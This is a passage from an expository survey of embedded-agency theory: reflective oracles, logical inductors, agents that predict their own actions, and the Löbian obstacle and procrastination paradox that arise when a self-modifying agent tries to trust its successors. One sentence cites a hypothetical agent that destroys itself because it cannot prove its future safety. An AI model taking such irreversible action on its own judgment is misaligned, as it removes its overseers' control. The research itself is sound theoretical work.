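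An agent that models itself can't meet this standard, because its own deliberation is one of the calculations. It needs sensible probabilities before it has finished thinking, and they have to change as it thinks, even if it observes nothing new. It also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, such as the probability that in a minute it will be confident about the lift. The diagonal argument is a problem for these too, because a statement about an agent's probabilities can be true exactly when the agent considers it unlikely.

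### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with the game Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails. But the first can predict that and switch to tails, and so on. If each program runs the other to predict its choice, neither finishes.

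In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain type of question in a single step. A reflective oracle $O$ takes a machine $M$ and a probability $p$, and answers the question "is $M$ more likely than $p$ to output 1?" The machine can toss coins and can also consult $O$. If $M$ always stops with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle has to satisfy

$$P(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,\qquad\qquad P(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0.$$

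If the two probabilities are equal, $O$ may answer at random.

Now consider a machine $L$ that asks $O$ whether it is more likely than ½ to output 1, and then does the opposite. If $x$ is the probability that $O$ answers 1, then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. There are three cases:

- If $1-x$ is more than ½, $O$ has to answer 1. Then $x=1$ and $1-x=0$, a contradiction.
- If $1-x$ is less than ½, $O$ has to answer 0. Then $x=0$ and $1-x=1$, also a contradiction.
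- If $1-x$ is exactly ½, $O$ may answer at random, and $x=\tfrac12$ is consistent.

As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin toss. The mapmaker's problem had a similar solution, but it worked only if the road builders agreed to toss a coin. $L$ needs no coin or agreement to behave randomly, because it always contradicts the oracle's answer, which is itself random. Fallenstein and her co-authors prove that a single oracle can satisfy the conditions for all machines at once.

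An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. Suppose the robot values taking the stairs (action 0) at 0.6 and taking the lift (action 1) at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its designers build a machine $E$ that simulates what would happen after each action and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{lift})-u(\text{stairs})+1}{2}=\frac{0.8-0.6+1}{2}=0.6.$$

The robot asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, gets the answer 1, and takes the lift. The simulated world can contain other agents that consult the same oracle without causing an infinite loop. Fallenstein and colleagues show that when such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time. The description of the world needs no separate list of players, because agents are ordinary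 parts of the world, like rocks.

No computer could work as a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, which means an algorithm can produce guesses that approach the right answers, though one can't generally tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter consider this promising because there is then an algorithm for a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and it can improve the longer it runs. They are mainly concerned that this agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

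The assumption about computing power also removes most of the original problem. Asking the oracle about a machine takes one step, whether that machine runs for ten steps or a billion years, so a small robot could use the oracle to predict a far more powerful one. But a real robot has to form beliefs about computations it has no time to run, and reflective oracles don't explain how.

$O(M,p)$ also has no time index. The oracle gives the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, at 9:00 and at 14:00. The robot can use it to form consistent beliefs about what its program does with a given input, but those beliefs don't change as the robot thinks, and it can't learn from them which input it has now.

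### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and his co-authors describe a reasoner whose probabilities do change as it computes. They picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of a formal language and a column for every day. The entry $P_n(\varphi)$ is the reasoner's probability for the sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$. A separate, slower process proves theorems one by one, and the reasoner's task is to give good probabilities to sentences long before this process reaches them.

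To define "good", they treat each probability as a price. A share in $\varphi$ is worth 1 dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, and on day $n$ anyone can buy or sell it for $P_n(\varphi)$ dollars. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that meets two conditions:

- **Speed.** The trader has to work out its strategy for day $n$ in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$.
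- **Continuity.** Its orders have to vary smoothly with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't switch it abruptly from buying to selling.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is called a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a limited amount until somebody proves the theorem. From then on, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep that price.

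Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing number of traders into one, then searches for prices at which the combined strategy can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. These gains total at most a dollar over all days, so the combined strategy never exploits the market. Suitable prices always exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between.

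A logical inductor can learn patterns before anyone proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, no general proof of this exists, and each run takes far longer than the one before. Once $n$ is large enough, the inductor will be almost certain by day $n$ that run $n$ will output one of the three numbers, even if that run won't finish for years. If the digits of π have no pattern that a fast trader could find, the inductor's probability that a distant digit is a 7 will be about 10 per cent. A robot that formed beliefs this way could learn which routes its own planner tends to choose without waiting for the planner to finish.

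The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and nobody can calculate in general how many days it needs before its prices become reliable. It also cannot focus its computation on a particular question, so Dudley could not make it work on the ropes instead of π.

### Beliefs about today's and later beliefs

The prices come from a computation, so the formal language has sentences about them, such as "$P_{40}(\varphi)$ is between 0.7 and 0.8". Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a logical inductor learns to judge such sentences correctly. Take any sequence of sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\ldots$ that a fast program can write down, and any two bounds $a$ and $b$:

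- If $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is clearly between $a$ and $b$, then $P_n(\text{“}a<P_n(\varphi_n)<b\text{”})$ is close to 1.
- If $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is clearly outside that range, then $P_n(\text{“}a<P_n(\varphi_n)<b\text{”})$ is close to 0.

As $n$ grows, the margin that counts as "clearly" shrinks to zero, and so does the error in the second price.

Here the belief and the belief about it have the same index, whereas in step logic the agent finds out at step 6 what it believed at step 5. The inductor avoids this introspection lag because it searches for a whole set of prices that fit together, including the prices of sentences about the prices, instead of settling its prices first and then inspecting them. The search still causes a delay within each day, because the robot has only the previous day's prices to act on until the search ends.

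These results describe what happens in the long run and guarantee nothing about any particular day. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to a robot that has to make one important decision on day 23.

Two further results concern later beliefs. If $m$ is a later day and $E_n$ is the inductor's expected value on day $n$, then in the long run

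$$P_n(\varphi_n)\approx E_n\big[P_m(\varphi_n)\big].$$

A robot that is 60 per cent confident that its planner will choose the lift may expect to be certain either way by tomorrow. But it can't expect to be 90 per cent confident on average, because it would then already be 90 per cent confident today. The second result is a form of self-trust. Roughly, the inductor's probability for a sentence, on the assumption that it will later give the sentence a probability above $p$, is at least about $p$:

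$$P_n\big(\varphi_n\mid P_m(\varphi_n)>p\big)\gtrsim p.$$

A system that reasons only by proof can't have the corresponding trust in all its own proofs, because of Löb's theorem.

Both results depend on the sentences keeping the same truth value. A robot that hears the time signal is certain that it is noon and expects to be certain a minute later that it is not. For the sentence "it is noon now", the left side of the first formula would be 1 and the right side 0. The robot would be right both times, and it has no reason to adopt its later opinion now.

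### A sentence about its own price

Let $\chi_n$ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below $p$:

$$\chi_n\ \leftrightarrow\ P_n(\chi_n)<p.$$

Logicians have a standard technique for constructing such sentences. If the inductor considers $\chi_n$ unlikely, it is true, and if the inductor considers it likely, it is false. With $p=0.8$, a trader that knew this could make the following profits:

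| Price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ | Value of a share | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | 1 dollar | Buy | 30 cents |
| 79 cents | 1 dollar | Buy | 21 cents |
| 81 cents | Nothing | Sell | 81 cents |
| 90 cents | Nothing | Sell | 90 cents |

Suppose the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait until somebody had calculated $P_n$ and so proved $\chi_n$, and then buy the next. It would never risk more than 79 cents at a time and would make at least 21 cents on each share, so its profits would grow without limit. To satisfy the continuity condition, it could buy a full share at any price up to 79 cents and gradually less between 79 and 80. Similarly, if the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling. No trader can do this against a logical inductor,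 so the price must eventually stay between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any margin and any $p$ between 0 and 1, so the price of $\chi_n$ approaches $p$.

Each $\chi_n$ is still either true or false, and after day $n$ anyone who calculates the price precisely enough can see whether it was below 80 cents. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no trader can reliably tell in time which side it will be on. A buyer at 80 cents gains 20 cents if $\chi_n$ is true and loses 80 if it is false, so the trade is fair only if $\chi_n$ is true on about four days in five. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8.

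This doesn't conflict with the introspection result, which covers only prices that are clearly inside or outside a range. The sentence $\chi_n$ is "My price is below 0.8", and its price ends up too close to 0.8 for the result to apply. The inductor is nearly certain that this price is about 0.8 but uncertain which side of 0.8 it is on.

Sentences like $\chi_n$ are also why the formula for self-trust is only approximate. Let $\varphi_n$ be true exactly when its price on a later day $m$ is below 0.5. Given that this price will be exactly 0.5, the inductor should give $\varphi_n$ a probability near zero, because $\varphi_n$ is then false. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives $\varphi_n$ about one half. The precise version of the theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above $p$" with one that takes effect gradually as the price rises past $p$.

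### What the days count

A "day" in this theory is one stage of the reasoner's computation and has no fixed length. A computer might finish day 10 in a second and day 11 in a month. The inductor doesn't have to infer which day it is, because the algorithm receives the day number $n$ as an input, just as AIXI gets its turn number from the length of its history.

A sentence such as "$P_{40}(\varphi)>0.7$" is a fact of arithmetic, as true on day 1 as on day 1,000. The theory cannot include a sentence like "today is day 40" or "it is now 14:00". The theorem-proving process only ever adds to its list, so it could not add "it is now 14:00" at 14:00 and remove it a minute later, as active logic does with $\text{Now}(5)$. A share in "it is now 14:00" would also have no fixed value.

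The inductor could still learn dated facts about a clock. Garrabrant and his co-authors mention that some of the basic sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, though they leave this to later work. If the webcam showed a clock, the inductor could form beliefs about sentences such as "the clock reads 14:00 when day 40 begins". If each day lasted six minutes, the inductor should learn this pattern and predict the readings. The robot could then combine that belief with the $n$ it is given and work out what time day 40 began.

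By the time the robot has calculated $P_{40}$, however, it is 14:06. The robot could ask about the end of the day instead, which works as long as the days have predictable lengths. If somebody switches the robot off in the middle of day 40 and restarts it the next morning, the calculation continues where it stopped, and $P_{40}$ does not account for the missing night.

### Agents that predict their own actions

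The Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence framework of Meulemans and colleagues applies self-prediction to an agent that acts. Each universe $\lambda$ that the agent considers includes the agent, so it gives a probability to the agent's next action $a$ as well as to the percept $e$ that follows. After a history $h$, the agent updates the weight $w$ of each universe on both:

$$w(\lambda\mid h\,a\,e)\ \propto\ w(\lambda\mid h)\cdot\lambda(a\mid h)\cdot\lambda(e\mid h\,a).$$

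AIXI leaves out the middle factor, because it learns nothing about the world from its own choices.

Suppose units 7 and 8 come from the same production line and meet in a narrow corridor, where each has to give way or push on without seeing what the other does. Unit 7 considers four universes:

| What the robots do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both give way | 3/8 |
| Both push on | 3/8 |
| Only unit 7 gives way | 1/8 |
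| Only unit 8 gives way | 1/8 |

Before acting, unit 7 thinks there is an even chance that unit 8 will give way. If unit 7 gives way itself, it can rule out the second and fourth universes, and the probability that unit 8 also gives way rises to $\tfrac38\big/\big(\tfrac38+\tfrac18\big)=\tfrac34$. If it pushes on, the probability falls to ¼. The probability changes because unit 7's own action is evidence about a robot that thinks like it does. Meulemans and his co-authors show that agents of this kind can cooperate where standard game theory predicts they won't. They acknowledge that this reasoning follows evidential decision theory, and that a causal decision theorist would keep the probability at ½ whatever unit 7 did.

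The framework requires the agent to give every history a nonzero probability. This avoids the 0/0 that arises when an agent is certain it won't take some action. The agent can meet this requirement by including one universe in which everything happens at random.

The main convergence theorem assumes that the agent's overall predictions always give at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the true universe gives. Under this condition, with probability 1, the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts become as good as if it knew the true universe. The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs. Adding a missing universe to the agent's hypotheses changes its beliefs and therefore its behaviour, so the true universe may be missing again. Meulemans and his co-authors solve this with a "reflective universal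 inductor", a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They prove that one exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

One of their agents compares only its possible next actions and uses its self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. As the self-model learns how the agent chooses, it also learns to predict that the agent will keep improving. The agent therefore has beliefs about its future self that allow for change, and AIXI doesn't need such beliefs.

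*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) bears on the failure Wyeth and Hutter found in the trivial environment that repeats each action back. If actions and replies are single bits, every second bit of the history copies the one before. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule if the other bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum proves that a predictor $\xi$ with a reflective oracle always learns it.

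The proof uses a hypothesis $\nu$ about the predictor's own probabilities. At the unpredictable positions, $\nu$ gives the same probabilities as $\xi$, and at the others it predicts a copy with certainty. An ordinary predictor may have no such hypothesis, but the oracle lets $\xi$ include hypotheses that refer to $\xi$. It then follows that for some constant $c$ and every possible history $x$,

$$\xi(x)\ge 2^{-c}\,\nu(x).$$

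The constant $c$ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The two give equal probabilities at the unpredictable positions, so these cancel, and the product of the probabilities $\xi$ gives to the correct copies never falls below $2^{-c}$. If $c$ is 20, the predictor can only ever be as unsure as 50:50 about a copy at most 20 times. Kusum extends this to rules that give only a range of probabilities. An agent with such a predictor could learn how the world responds to its actions even if it never learned to predict those actions.

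Like AIXI, Kusum's predictor and the agents of Meulemans and his co-authors are given their position in the sequence, so they can't confuse two turns the way the robot with the faulty counter confuses two minutes. If their percepts include a clock, they can also learn any computable pattern in its readings, such as an advance of six minutes per turn. They could then know what the clock showed at the last percept and predict the next reading.

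While still thinking, neither could learn how much time has passed since the last percept. Both theories allow unlimited computation between two percepts, and the world does not change until that computation finishes. A real robot that thought for ten minutes would learn from its next clock reading that ten minutes had passed. To learn that the thinking had caused the delay, it would need a record of how long it had thought, but the histories in these theories contain only actions and percepts.

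## Relying on one's later selves

Most plans leave something for later. It makes sense for the delivery robot to put off a parcel from 13:50 to 14:30 only if it will still be running then, will remember the parcel and will decide to deliver it. AIXI can take all of this for granted because its formula has a $\max$ for every future turn, which amounts to assuming that it will choose well each time. An embedded agent's later self is part of the world, so a technician may update it, a fault may damage it, or the agent may rewrite it. The agent therefore has to predict what its later self will do, just as it predicts what the lift will do.

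The later self's actions will depend on what it believes by then, which the present agent usually can't work out in advance. *Vingean Reflection*, a post about a MIRI workshop, calls an agent Vingean if it can choose an action without having fully planned its later ones. The alternative is to start from the last step and plan for every contingency, which takes far more computation than a limited agent has. A limited agent therefore needs some general reason to expect its later self to choose well, without knowing what it will choose.

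### An equation without actions

Orseau and Ring make the later self an explicit part of the environment. They begin with an agent that outputs an action and a proposal for its own next program, after which the environment determines which program actually runs next. Since the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, separate observations are unnecessary, and so are separate actions. Finally they let the environment do the agent's computing as well. This leaves

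$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

- $\pi_t$ is the whole agent at step $t$, including its program and its memory. $\pi_{<t}$ is the series of agents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the series up to and including it.
- $\Pi$ is the set of all possible agents, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains those that are at most $\tilde l$ bits long. The limit applies only to the first agent.
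- $\rho$ is the environment. It gives the probability of each possible next agent, given the series so far.
- $u$ is the utility of a series of agents, between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The weights add up to 1.
- $V$ is the expected total of weighted utility still to come, and $\pi^*$ is the best first agent.

At every step, the environment computes a new agent from the series of agents so far. When the robot reads a clock, for example, the environment produces a robot with a different memory. Utility depends only on this series, so Orseau and Ring allow $\pi_t$, after the first step, to cover as much of the world as the designers care about, even all of it.

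Suppose that $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$ and the designers have two programs to choose from. The fast one earns a utility of 1 at every step, but at each step there is a 20 per cent chance that something overwrites it for good, after which it earns nothing. The careful one spends some of its effort on protecting its memory. It earns only 0.8, but it always survives. Both have an expected utility of 0.8 at the next step, but over the long run

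$$V(\text{fast})=\sum_{t\ge2}2^{-t}\cdot0.8^{\,t-1}=\tfrac13,\qquad V(\text{careful})=\sum_{t\ge2}2^{-t}\cdot0.8=0.4.$$

The careful program is better. AIXI's definition can't represent the difference, because nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI.

The main objection to the formula is that it takes the standpoint of a designer outside the world, who chooses only $\pi_1$. Everything afterwards follows from $\rho$. Orseau and Ring acknowledge this, writing that only the programmers who pick the first program exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. A robot that is already running would have to find out which step it has reached and which part of the world it is, and the formula doesn't show how to do either.

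The formula also assumes a distribution $\rho$ over how the world behaves, which naturalized induction is supposed to provide. Which agent is best depends heavily on $\rho$, because for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent nothing and gives every other agent full reward. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution adjusted for what we know, but admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

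The formula also doesn't explain how an agent should reason about itself. It assigns a value to every possible agent and selects the one with the highest, so the selected agent reasons about itself to whatever extent raises its value. This is a reasonable definition of what designers want, but it doesn't give them or the agent a method.

### Löb's theorem

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that an agent deciding what its next version should be faces the same problem as the designers. They study an agent that makes this decision by proof. It has a fallback policy, which supplies a default action such as doing nothing. A clever program that nobody fully trusts, the suggester, may propose another action $a$ after an observation $o$, together with a proof that

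$$EU(o,a)\ \ge\ EU(o,\text{fallback}(o)),$$

where $EU$ is expected utility. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. The proof has to be in some fixed theory $T$, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. As long as the theorems of $T$ are true, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

Suppose the suggester proposes a software update. The updated robot will work in the same way and check proofs in the same theory. Today's robot doesn't know what the updated robot will do, but it could reason as follows:

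1. The updated robot will either take its fallback action or take an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
3. So whatever the updated robot does will be at least as good as its fallback action.

A person who trusts $T$ would accept this argument. But the robot has to carry it out within $T$, and there step 2 causes trouble because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If $\Box P$ means "$T$ proves $P$", Demski and Garrabrant write the theorem as

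$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

In words, if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true", then $T$ already proves $P$. The proof uses a sentence $S$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $S$, then $P$":

1. Suppose $T$ proves $S$. Then $T$ also proves the equivalent sentence $\Box S\to P$.
2. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so $T$ also proves that it proves $S$, which is $\Box S$.
3. From these two, $T$ proves $P$. Therefore, if $T$ proves $S$, it proves $P$, and $T$ is strong enough to establish this itself.
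4. By assumption, $T$ also proves $\Box P\to P$. Together with the previous step, this gives a proof in $T$ of $\Box S\to P$.
5. But $\Box S\to P$ is equivalent to $S$, so $T$ proves $S$ and therefore proves $P$.

If $P$ is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to $T$ proving its own consistency, and the conclusion is that $T$ proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For the robot, $P$ can be "driving into the lift shaft is at least as good as the fallback action". If $T$ contains step 2 for every action, it proves this sentence and the corresponding sentence for every other action. Fallenstein and Soares remark that the fallback policy would then be the worst possible policy.

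If $T$ doesn't contain step 2, the robot can't approve the update, however harmless it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky introduces the term "tiling" for agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the succession of agents forms a repeating pattern.

The obstacle remains even if nobody changes the software. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code alone as replacing the agent with an identical one, so the robot has the same difficulty with itself a minute from now. In an extreme case described in *Vingean Reflection*, an agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe in the future.

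The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than continuing unchanged. The machine can't prove that its proof system is consistent, so it can't rule out that its unmodified self will find a contradiction, use it to "prove" anything, and happen to approve the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

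The obstacle remains for agents with limited computing power, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources. The problem also arises outside set theory. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if the agent can form self-referential sentences such as $S$. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this.

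### A countdown of theories

A theory can't vouch for itself, but a stronger theory can vouch for it. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus, for every formula $\varphi$, the axiom

$$\text{if } T_n \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi.$$

A robot that uses $T_7$ can now approve a successor that uses $T_6$, because $T_7$ contains the version of step 2 that the argument needs. That successor can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. If the robot starts with $T_7$ on Monday and updates itself every night, it reaches $T_0$ the following Monday and can't approve another update in this way.

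Starting with a higher number only delays the end. If every step of reasoning counts as a new agent and takes a tenth of a second, $T_{1000}$ lasts less than two minutes. Each successor also has to reason with a weaker theory than the agent that created it, as Hibbard (2015) observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, although self-improvement is usually meant to increase capability.

### The procrastination paradox

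If there were a theory that allowed every agent to trust the next one without a countdown, it might seem to solve the problem. In 2013 Yudkowsky described how such trust can go wrong, and Fallenstein and Soares give a version with a button. An agent wants the button to be pressed at some time, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. It reasons:

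1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found a proof that somebody will press it later even if I don't.
3. If I find such a proof, its conclusion is true.
4. Either way, the button will get pressed.
5. So I can wait.

The agent waits, and at the next step it goes through the same argument and waits again. It never presses the button, although at every step it has proved that it will.

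In the notation above, pressing is the fallback action, with $EU(\text{press})=1$. Waiting is worth whatever the next self's action is worth:

$$EU(\text{wait})=EU(\text{the next self's action}).$$

If $T$ contains its own version of step 2, the agent can prove that its next self's action is at least as good as pressing, so $EU(\text{wait})\ge1$ and the agent may wait. But if the next self also waits, the equation reduces to $EU(\text{wait})=EU(\text{wait})$, which is true for any value. Each self relies on the next for the value of waiting, and none of them ever presses.

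An agent that uses plain ZFC can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Why a deadline helps

The premise about time that makes the paradox possible is that there is always a later step, at which pressing the button would be just as good. If the button has to be pressed by step 20, the same reasoning leads to success:

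- At step 20, waiting means failure, so the agent presses the button if it hasn't done so already.
- At step 19, the agent can prove that its next self will press the button, so it may wait.
- At step 18, it can prove that its next self will either press the button or correctly rely on the one after that. The same holds for every earlier step.

The agent may still put the task off until the last moment, but it does complete it. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the chain of trust as a recursion that needs a base case, which it has in a finite universe but not in an endless one. The hierarchy from $T_7$ to $T_0$ also provides a base case. An agent with $T_7$ may wait for up to seven steps, but its successor with $T_0$ can't justify waiting any longer and presses the button.

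Numbering the steps isn't enough to make the agent succeed, so its failure doesn't require the situation to be identical at every step, as it was at both intersections for the absent-minded driver. In Marcello Herreshoff's "waterfall", one of the attempted repairs, every successor uses a different theory, and the agents still put off the task forever.

A deadline in an agent's goal helps only if the agent has a correct belief about the present time. If the robot's step counter is one behind, the robot will believe at step 20 that it is still step 19, rely on its next self to act, and miss the deadline.

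One commenter on the Alignment Forum post doubts that an agent could, in practice, keep leaving the button to its later selves forever. Hibbard argues more generally that definitions of AI can avoid the mathematical problems of infinity by using only finite sets, since our universe is finite. This seems right as a description of real robots, which don't last forever. Another commenter defends the problem because a person sees immediately that nobody will press the button unless somebody stops waiting, so a theory of reasoning that misses this is incomplete.

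### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to make the agent care when the button gets pressed. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.99. Then

$$EU(\text{wait})=0.99\cdot EU(\text{the next self's action})\le0.99,$$

and pressing now is worth 1, so the agent presses. If every self waited, the equation would now be $x=0.99x$, whose only solution is $x=0$. A constant 1 per cent risk of breaking down at each step would have the same effect, so a realistic robot usually has some reason not to wait.

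However, discounting changes the goal. A commenter on the reflective oracles post illustrates this by asking whether there is any time at which it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilisation to end as to last indefinitely. Discounting implies that there is such a time.

Fallenstein and Soares combine discounting with a more limited form of trust. Fallenstein had shown that there is an infinite sequence of theories $T_1,T_2,T_3,\ldots$, all of whose theorems are true, such that each $T_n$ proves

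$$\text{if } T_{n+1} \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi$$

for every $\varphi$ of the form "for all $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a computer can check $\psi(\ell)$ for any given $\ell$. An example is "up to step $\ell$, the robot has not damaged anything". The index goes up instead of down, so the trust never runs out.

The restriction excludes the claim that caused the paradox, "the button gets pressed at some time." If that claim is false, nobody can tell at any step, because somebody might still press the button later. The restriction allows "the robot never damages anything," because if that is false, anybody can see it by checking the step at which the robot damages something. It also allows "the button gets pressed by step 20," because a computer can check it.

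A claim about expected discounted utility also fits the restriction. The steps after $\ell$ can add at most their total weight, which shrinks towards zero as $\ell$ grows. The agent can therefore replace a claim about the whole infinite future with a sequence of claims about finite stretches of it.

*Vingean Reflection* compares several of these approaches, including model polymorphism and a "consistency waterfall", which relies on such a sequence of theories. In model polymorphism, the agent's theory contains a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified number. When a successor proves something about $\kappa$, the agent may conclude only that it holds for $\kappa-1$. This resembles the countdown, but it has no fixed starting point, so it never reaches zero. A comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agent never discovers anything about $\kappa$ and can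 always approve another successor.

| Approach | Can it approve successors without end? | Does the button get pressed? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ZFC | No | Yes | It can't approve even harmless updates |
| $T_7$ down to $T_0$ | No | Yes, after at most seven steps | Successors reason with weaker and weaker theories |
| Herreshoff's waterfall | Yes | No | It procrastinates |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes | Yes | The agent has to switch to a new theory at every step |
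| Model polymorphism | Yes | Yes | It trusts a copy's later decisions but not its present one |

The last two pass both tests, but *Vingean Reflection* describes further problems that they don't solve. Suppose the robot sees an exact copy of itself work through a long calculation at a fork and then turn left. Turning left too would save time, but with model polymorphism the robot can't, because it doesn't trust a copy about what to do right now. One commenter thinks some caution is healthy. If the robot could rely on any evidence of its own choice, a reliable predictor could tell the robot that it was about to turn left, and the robot would conclude that turning left must be safe. The post therefore adds the condition that some copy must actually have done the calculation.

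An agent can have the same problem with its earlier selves. Suppose the robot proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and infers that it proved the theorem. By Löb's theorem, it can't in general conclude from this that the theorem is true, so the robot would have to prove the theorem again. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the robot should act on a statement if it can show that it has a proof of it, or a proof that it has a proof, and so on, without adding the statement itself to its theorems. This makes the notebook usable but doesn't solve the original problem, because the robot can't tell in advance how many layers of "it has a proof that" a successor's conclusions will need. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) develops a related idea, in which the system has a separate predicate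 for what an agent may assert, and applies it to a chain of successors and to machines that modify their own code.

### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that uses probabilities can avoid it. A logical inductor, for example, comes to trust its own later probabilities. But the procrastination paradox can still arise without proofs. In the version with reflective oracles, agent $i$ has to press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and otherwise may press it or not. Let $b_i$ be the oracle's probability that agent $i$ or a later one presses the button.

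If $b_i$ were below 1, then $b_{i+1}$ would be below 1 too, since a press by a later agent also counts towards $b_i$. Agent $i$ would then have to press, which would make $b_i$ equal to 1. So the oracle must set every $b_i$ to 1. This is consistent even if every agent waits, because each is certain that a later one will press.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to change its later selves. They divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

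Their results concern updateless decision theory. In the version that chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once, it is easy to prove that the agent can trust its later selves. If payoffs depend only on what the agent does and not on how it reaches its decisions, it gains nothing by rewriting itself that it couldn't gain by choosing the same behaviour from the start. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to rely at one moment on its judgement at another.

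In an earlier version of the theory, the agent chooses a response only to its current input, so it does have to rely on its choices at other moments. This can go wrong even when its goal stays the same. Suppose somebody asks the robot twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. The robot knows which occasion it is. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green twice, 5 dollars for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If on each occasion it is 80 per cent confident that its other choice is red, then red is worth $0.8\cdot5=4$ dollars and green is worth $0.2\cdot10=2$. It picks red both times and gets 5 dollars instead of 10.

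Demski and colleagues assume that the agent faces no such coordination problems. They then prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it knows the rule its later self will use to choose but not what that self will choose. Under these conditions, the robot gains nothing at 13:50 by rewiring itself so that it has to deliver the parcel at 14:30.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has strong assumptions. Each modification may change the response to only one observation. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A robot that expects a low battery to cut its reasoning short at 14:30 doesn't meet this condition, so it may be right to decide in advance.

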